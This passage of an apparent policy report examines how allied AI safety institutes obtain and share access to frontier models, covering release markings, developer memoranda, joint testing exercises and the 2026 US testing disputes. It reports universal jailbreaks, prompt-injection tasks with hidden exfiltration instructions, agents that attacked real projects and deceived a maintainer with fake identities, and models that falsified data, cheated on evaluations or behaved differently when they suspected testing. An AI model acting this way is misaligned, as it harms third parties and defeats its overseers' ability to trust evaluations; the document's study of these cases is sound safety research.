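An institute that adopted the labels without reading the definitions could easily share too much. If it marked the scores GREEN without defining the community, recipients could pass them to the whole cybersecurity field, so it would have to specify the network's members as the community. AMBER carries a similar risk because it lets recipients share with their "clients", which for a national team includes its stakeholders and constituents. The risk is greater in speech, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises in its *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) that listeners should treat as CLEAR anything a speaker has not labelled. On that reading, a tester who phoned an ally with an unlabelled finding would have cleared it for publication.

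The protocol is not legally binding and is not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a recipient government might have to disclose a result marked RED. But its AMBER+STRICT results are easier to act on than ORCON material, which ODNI says no one may use for operational action without permission. CISA lets a recipient use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organisations as long as it does not show them the document. An ally could therefore tell its hospitals to fix a certain kind of flaw without revealing how it knew.

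Classified results also need a release marking, which tells US officials which foreigners may see them. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls: Foreign Disclosure and Release Markings* describes four:

- **NOFORN:** No foreign government may see the information in any form without the originator's consent.
- **REL TO:** The countries on an attached list may have it.
- **DISPLAY ONLY:** Listed countries may see it but not keep a copy.
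- **RELIDO:** The originator leaves the decision to a disclosure official.

An agency can combine REL TO with ORCON, so that the foreign recipients on the original distribution list can have a document but not pass it on. This combination would suit the methods in the cyber report. A document takes the most protective marking of any of its parts, which is another reason to keep the four versions in separate files.

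If US agencies began to classify evaluation results, they might follow existing habits in choosing which allies could see them. The page containing the 2006 note was marked for release to the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners. Only four of those countries belong to the ten-member AI network. Other members, such as Japan or France, could receive AI results if officials chose to add them to the release list.

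### The halt in US public reports

In June 2026, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the US center to stop publishing its model assessments. According to the Wall Street Journal's story in the Hindustan Times, the halt was to last while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* explains.

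Unnamed people familiar with the matter gave that reason and also described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and some were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work the center was already doing. The struggle took place amid national-security worries about models such as Mythos. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not explain why publication had to stop.

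Cairncross may already have had some authority over the center. In October, CNA carried a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to co-manage the center about six months earlier, roughly two months before the halt.

The official reason has become less convincing with time. MeriTalk cited an Axios report from early August that the White House had met its deadline for the new testing framework but had not disclosed its contents or start date. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, and the center was still not publishing them on 8 November. The framework is only one step in carrying out the order, so the government may not have finished, but allies have no date for when the reports will resume.

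The DeepSeek evaluation gives an idea of what allies have lost. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. An allied institute can run the public benchmarks itself but cannot reproduce the private ones. Allies had some reason to read the results cautiously, because Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". But the figures were public, so a small institute could use them without negotiating with anyone.

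Britain probably lost less than other allies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Britain has a memorandum with the US center on sharing research and model testing. UK AISI and the center have also continued at least some joint work. UK AISI lists a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, next to posts from late July, so the halt evidently did not stop the British from publishing a finding they shared with the center. This is weak evidence about American models, though, because testing an open-weight model does not require the developer's permission, and the White House has an interest in publicising the shortcomings of Chinese systems. Its AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of those systems.

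A network member with no such arrangement often had only the public version. Without it, the member cannot tell whether the center has tested a new American model, or whether any test found something alarming. A private summary from Washington would help only partly, because an ally would need the scores and methods to check that political appointees had not softened the findings.

Allies may find it harder still to get results if security agencies take over the testing. Analysts told the Journal that the center could share its findings as a civilian agency, but would probably stop doing so under tighter security control. Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. The director also makes the final decision when one US agency refuses to let another pass on originator-controlled (ORCON)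 material. ODNI's guidance gives this right of appeal to US agencies that receive the material, so an allied institute that wanted a classified result would probably need a US agency to argue its case.

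## What have the agreements so far promised?

Institutes have mostly obtained access through memoranda of understanding, short documents in which two parties set out what they intend to do together. If a memorandum is not legally binding, neither party can sue the other for backing out. The parties have published some memoranda in full. For others, they have released only an announcement or a summary, usually without saying how long the arrangement lasts or how it ends.

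### The US center and the developers

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for the center to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as non-binding.

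NIST did not announce how long before release the center would get a model, or whether the model's safeguards would be on. It also did not define "major", so a company could presumably withhold an update it considered minor.

The UK institute was not a party to either memorandum, but NIST said the US center planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration" with it. To contribute much, UK staff would have needed to see some of the American findings or test the same models themselves, but NIST did not promise them either kind of access.

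In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Staff from across the US government may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. That describes what companies often do, so the center may have no firm promise of such access.

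The center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name those partnerships, but they are probably the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also did not say what had changed, so the terms announced in August 2024 may no longer apply.

The 2026 announcement does not mention Britain or any other ally. The center may still have been sharing with them, and Microsoft announced agreements with the US and UK institutes together. But allies had less written text to rely on in 2026 than in 2024.

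### The UK's memoranda with developers

The British technology department has published the full text of memoranda with three developers. They deal mostly with economic matters such as public services, scientific research and data centres, and the AI Security Institute gets a paragraph or less in each. All three are "voluntary, not legally binding". They differ a good deal in what they offer the institute:

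- **Anthropic, February 2025:** In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They do not mention access to models.
- **OpenAI, July 2025:** In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties expect to work together on the same subjects. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Again there is no promise of access.
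- **Google DeepMind, December 2025:** In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months, which takes it to about December 2028.

Google DeepMind's memorandum has the strongest wording, but the parties did not define "priority". The company could give the institute a model one day before release, with all its safeguards on, and still claim to have complied as long as no other outside tester got it sooner. The memorandum also does not specify how many queries the institute may send or which version it will receive.

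The British government signed its understanding with another American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

UK AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the memorandum covers shared data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's economic effects. The institute presented it as building on two years of collaboration, including tests of frontier models. Google DeepMind was therefore already letting the institute test its models before it promised priority access.

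Microsoft's agreement with the institute is mainly about research too. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the partners will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations. The parallel US agreement focuses on adversarial testing methods, including shared datasets and workflows. Microsoft wrote that both agreements include work to test its frontier models, but it did not announce when either institute would receive them.

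Some companies have given UK AISI more than they promised. Anthropic supplied Mythos for testing in April 2026, although its memorandum does not mention model access. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, as part of "voluntary collaborations". However, the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the top models, according to the version of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

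British ministers can use this record to defend the voluntary system, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did in summer 2026, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he did not rule out legislation. A loose text has the advantage that companies will sign it quickly, and a list of exact testing rights might soon be out of date.

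Outsiders cannot check how well the arrangement works, and Parliament might not find out for months if a company quietly stopped supplying models. A parliamentary question in January 2026 was about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

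Smaller allies have also signed memoranda. In October 2025, the Japanese institute agreed with Anthropic to exchange information and best practice on how companies evaluate their models, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). Australia also signed a memorandum with Anthropic. The Australian Government (2026) published it on 1 April as a statement of "shared understanding and intent".

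### Agreements between institutes

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, do research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and contracts.

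Suppose a developer gives the UK institute a model on condition that the results stay within the institute. Because the memorandum refers to "contracts", the institute could withhold those results from the US government and still comply. How much the two governments can share therefore depends partly on the terms each has accepted from companies.

British accounts of the memorandum differ on model access. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes an agreement to "share model access". The government's summary doesn't mention this, and neither does Donelan's statement to Parliament two weeks after the signing, in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The summary covers only key elements, so the full text could contain more. But an institute that passed on its log-in without the developer's consent would probably lose it, so an agreement to share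 access can't have meant much unless the companies agreed.

The two institutes soon went beyond joint work on public models. In June 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the US center, which had no announced promise of access from Anthropic until it signed its own memorandum with the company in August. Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Because both institutes were working with unreleased models, these tests needed the companies' cooperation as well as an understanding between governments.

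The two governments addressed the partnership again in a later and broader technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom. Its clause on the institutes refers to best practices in measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges. The clause does not list shared results or joint tests, but its list is only illustrative.

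Britain's memorandum with Australia offers less to an institute that wants to test models. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not list model access among the memorandum's aims.

### The terms side by side

In this table, "not announced" means that the parties' announcement or summary leaves the term out. "No term" means that the full text is public and contains no such term.

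| Agreement | Legal force | What is promised, and when | What may be passed on | Duration and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | Not binding, according to Jackson | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | Feedback to the companies, prepared with the UK institute; other sharing not announced | Not announced; probably renegotiated by May 2026 |
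| US center with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Not announced | Testing before release, assessment afterwards, research | Evaluators from across the US government may take part; sharing with allies not announced | Not announced |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Not binding | Continued research with the UK institute; no promise of access | No term | No term |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Not binding | Possibly a programme for sharing technical information; no promise of access | No term | No term |
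| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Not binding | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; no timing | Data protection rules only; no term on test results | 36 months; no exit term |
| UK institute with Google DeepMind (research), December 2025 | Not announced | Shared data and ideas, joint publications | Not announced | Not announced |
| UK institute with Microsoft, May 2026 | Not announced | Research on evaluations and safeguards; some testing of Microsoft's models, timing not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
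| UK with US, April 2024 | Not announced; the summary uses "intend" | Shared methods, research, at least one joint test on a public model | Information from all their activities, within law and contracts | Not announced |
| UK with Australia, May 2026 | Not announced | Shared expertise and joint research; no access announced | Information on capabilities, risks and testing practice | Not announced |
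| Network's joint exercises, from November 2024 | Not announced | Joint work on test methods; no access announced | Published findings, with scores anonymised in the two later exercises | Not announced |

### What the network tested together

Members of the international network have run three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The second followed in February 2025, and the third, which was larger, dealt with AI agents. The network's other nine members all took part in the later two exercises, but the United States was not listed as a participant in either.

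The February exercise tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts came from public test sets and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Members then marked the answers in languages their staff knew.

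On average, human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

Vij and colleagues also had a third model mark the answers. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. It often passed answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful details. These figures come from a single run in each language, so small differences mean little.

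The Canadian team found a different problem with one prompt, which was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. An institute that borrows another's test has to check for such legal differences before it can use the score.

Singapore led the agent exercise's work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

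The larger model, which had closed weights, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%. The low pass rates only partly reflect dangerous behaviour, because for some kinds of task Seah and colleagues also counted it as a failure if an agent refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

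The UK institute led the cybersecurity half of the exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, to find out how much the test settings affect the score. Doubling each agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the virtual machines mattered more, because agents ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI warned that the success rates may therefore be too low. The Australian and EU teams analysed the transcripts with colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

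The main tests used models that anyone could download, except for the closed-weight agent and one closed-weight model that helped to mark its work. The participants did not name the agent or indicate that it was unreleased. The Korean institute ran it five times at each of 11 settings, which would be easy to do with a commercial product. So the exercises almost certainly involved no pre-release access.

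These exercises are therefore weak evidence that the network could share a restricted model. Six institutes would find it much harder to share transcripts from an unreleased model, because the developer might object.

They do show that institutes with very different resources can divide up an evaluation and agree on how to mark it. Kenya, for example, wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France tested different instructions for the model that marked the agents. That experience would be useful if developers ever allowed a joint test of a restricted model. But Vij and colleagues named the two models without revealing which had earned which score, even though both had open weights and anyone could test them. Members will probably be even more careful about an unreleased model.

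### Is there a right to access, or a procedure for ending it?

None of the published texts gives an allied institute an enforceable right to access. Google DeepMind's promise to the UK institute comes closest, but it is not binding. The US center's agreements include clearer promises of pre-release testing, but to the US government's own testers. An ally could benefit if the center chose to share its results and the companies and the White House allowed it.

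Binding contracts may exist alongside the memoranda. All three British texts are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and the UK–US summary refers to contracts that limit what the institutes can share. Such contracts would more likely require an institute to keep a company's secrets than require the company to hand over its next model. An institute could then be legally bound to confidentiality while its access still depended on the company's goodwill.

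The published texts also have no procedure for ending or restoring access. Google DeepMind's memorandum has an expiry date, but the company could stop supplying models well before then, without giving notice or reasons, and not break a binding promise. The parties set no terms for tests under way or for results the institute already held. An institute that loses access to a model has to find out informally how to regain it.

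In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute could not accuse Anthropic of breaking their published memorandum, because it did not commit the company to providing any model.

A binding contract would have strengthened the institute's position against a company that changed its mind, but it would have offered much less protection against the US government, because a contract cannot exempt a company from its own country's export law. None of the three British memoranda sets out what the parties would do if the US government forbade the access.

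## What does testing by an allied institute add?

A government that asks for another country's unreleased models can argue that its tests make those models safer. This argument depends on the claims that the tests reveal something useful, that nobody else would have found it, and that the testers need the model before release. Each can be true without the others. The published tests from 2025 and 2026 support the first claim well, but the other two only partly.

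Nearly all the evidence comes from the UK institute and from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tested. All three would like the cooperation to look worthwhile, so the specific flaws and numbers they report are stronger evidence than their praise.

### Weaknesses in safeguards

In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which had not yet been released. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which might otherwise have shut the testers out.

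The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and met with OpenAI's team about once a week. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers, and the institute's testers then attacked the new version. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. Its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (one method that works for many harmful requests), and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

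British and American testers also attacked Anthropic's classifiers, in some cases before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found a range of vulnerabilities, including one universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic did not say which institute found the jailbreak.

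Neither company published a before-and-after measurement, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the repairs made attacks. Still, companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, a rough sign of progress. The testers could still get past every system they tested, and their reports were probably only one cause of the improvement.

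### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. UK AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

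*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, provided better evidence of progress. The later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

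These networks were easy targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted that they had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. So the institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended.

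The British government acted quickly on the December result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any systems they cannot patch or monitor. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said none of the advice was new but it had become more urgent. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation.

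### Agents that went beyond their task

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, that agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking task. The institute had run the task with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

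In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute accepted part of the blame, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. The runs show that this behaviour is possible, but they do not show how common it would be elsewhere.

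The institute then built a new test from recent real cases of this kind. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it put the model into simulated hacking evaluations where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated the internet. The testers could read Astra's raw reasoning, and the model's cyber classifiers were off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

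OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, gives a different figure from the same testing programme. Astra showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the testers ruled out access more explicitly. The 29.2% must come from other runs or another way of counting, so the difference between it and the 12% is not evidence of a rise.

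Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. The institute could not rule this out, but it noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

### Would anyone else have found the same?

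OpenAI's own tests of Astra found the opposite. The company set very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier route to the answer in nearby systems that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those systems 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the UK test found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol did.

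Both results may be right. OpenAI planted two services as targets inside a test environment, whereas the UK institute simulated a whole internet, with software projects to corrupt and developers to deceive. OpenAI warned that its result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. Each organisation seems to have built its test around the incident it knew best. OpenAI's test followed its agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face in July, and the UK institute's followed attacks on open-source projects like the one in its own runs. Anyone who read only OpenAI's test would have underestimated the risk.

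A second outside tester would not necessarily have corrected it. Apollo Research also tested Astra before release and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days, and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, so Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence either way.

The US center stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders cannot know what the US government found. The center may have tested Astra and privately reported the same result to OpenAI. The UK test adds something that OpenAI's published tests lacked, but it can't show that the US government missed it.

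The 2025 work is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it spot issues it "might otherwise miss", but it also put more than 5,000 hours into other tests of its biological safeguards and did not say how many of the British findings also came up in those tests. The US center found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In OpenAI's account, the British worked on biological safeguards and the Americans on the security of agents. Neither had much chance to find the other's flaws, so the results are better evidence for dividing the work between institutes than for having two do the same job.

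The general problem was already known when the UK institute disclosed its July runs. The Hugging Face break-in was public, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another independent tester announced similar cases on the same day. The UK runs added a case in which a model made a sustained attempt to deceive a real person without being instructed to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that this was the clearest example the institute had seen.

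OpenAI didn't need the UK institute's tests to learn that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities either. Before the launch, OpenAI explained that its own investigation had already placed the model at the company's Critical level for cyber capability. Irregular, a private testing firm, also reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, though not in fully hardened targets. The models' success on the UK institute's hardened network does not contradict this, because the targets differed and the setup error helped the models. The institute's ranges are more useful for comparison, since it can run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through the same network. A developer normally can't do that with a rival's unreleased model, although a private tester with access to both could.

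### Did the testers need early access?

The tests differed in when they took place and in what anyone did with the findings.

| Test | When the testers had access | Did the developer have the result before release? | What is known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | From May, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August | At least some findings | Product configuration, policy enforcement, classifiers |
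| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | At least some findings | Patches and a new safeguard design |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Within six days of the announcement; start unclear | Unclear | No known change to the model |
| Runs with internet access, July 2026 | 25 to 28 July, in a routine comparison of two ranges | Not a pre-release check | The UK institute's own network controls and monitoring |
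| GPT-6 Astra in simulation, 2026 | Before release on 3 September | Yes | Nothing that OpenAI attributes to the test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 2026 | Before release, according to OpenAI | Unclear | NCSC advice to organisations |

The safeguard work is the best argument for early access. Testers attacked prototypes, so the companies could fix flaws before release. Findings after release can still be valuable. The US center found the two ChatGPT Agent flaws in the released product, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Users were exposed in the meantime, but OpenAI could fix every copy at once because it runs the product on its own servers. Early access had helped here too, because the center's team had used it to learn how the system worked.

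OpenAI received the British findings before it released Astra, and released the model anyway. It extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools, but it presented this as an extension of its internal system and did not credit the UK test. The Turkish news site TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes OpenAI as saying that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute had tested, but this does not show that the test caused them either.

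The results were more useful to customers on launch day than they would have been a month later. Customers could read that Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its task, and that stating the limits more clearly nearly stopped this in simulation. Anyone setting up an agent that week could have added such a statement.

The July runs needed deep access, with the filters off, but did not need the models to be unreleased. The institute could have run the Mythos range test weeks later and got the same score, but British organisations would have had less warning.

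### The costs of a second tester

In-depth testing takes up a developer's time. OpenAI built special configurations for the UK team, and Anthropic stayed in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. If six allies wanted the same treatment before each launch, a company would have to delay the launch, give each ally less time, or turn some away.

Each additional testing site also adds a risk of accidents. The unsanctioned actions in July went unnoticed for three days. The institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring eventually raised the alarm. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has since tightened its security, and in October AISI published an account of the changes and the remaining work. The developers had similar accidents that summer, so the risk exists wherever dangerous agents are tested.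 The incident did not involve a leak of model weights, which is a separate danger. Whether the benefit of another tester outweighs that danger depends on how the institute secures its access.

Supporters of a second tester can reply that evaluations often contain mistakes and that independent replication catches them. The first claim is certainly true. OpenAI had to correct Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some versions of the model used a label left in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. The UK institute had its faulty prompts in July and router error in Zero Energy, and it has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

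These cases show that errors are common, but in each one the organisation seems to have caught its own mistake, so they don't show that a second government finds them. The British and American institutes' joint tests also provide little evidence of this, because teams that work together can miss the same errors. In a proper replication, two teams would run the same tasks on the same version of a model, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished. There seems to be no published example involving an unreleased model.

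The UK institute learned something new about Astra because it designed a different test from OpenAI's. If it had repeated OpenAI's test, it would probably also have got a zero. An allied institute that wants to justify the developer's time would do better to bring its own scenarios, then let the developer or another institute rerun any alarming result.

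## How did the US withdraw and restore foreign access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, then lifted the ban on 30 June. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed a much less restrictive executive order, under which developers would volunteer their models for government testing.

### The executive order of 2 June

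Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify.

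The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered. It could then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Trump did not mention allies in the order, so he neither gave foreign governments and their safety institutes a role nor excluded them. Because he left "trusted partner" undefined, a developer and US officials could in theory choose the UK institute as one. But the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the operators Trump named elsewhere in the order were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An allied institute would also get access only after the US government. If a developer finished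 a model 40 days before launch and gave the government the full 30 days, an ally chosen as a trusted partner would have at most ten.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This gave developers only limited reassurance, because he also left the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Commerce soon used those powers to demand a licence under export law.

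### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models in cyber defence. Before the launch, the US government and the UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

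Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

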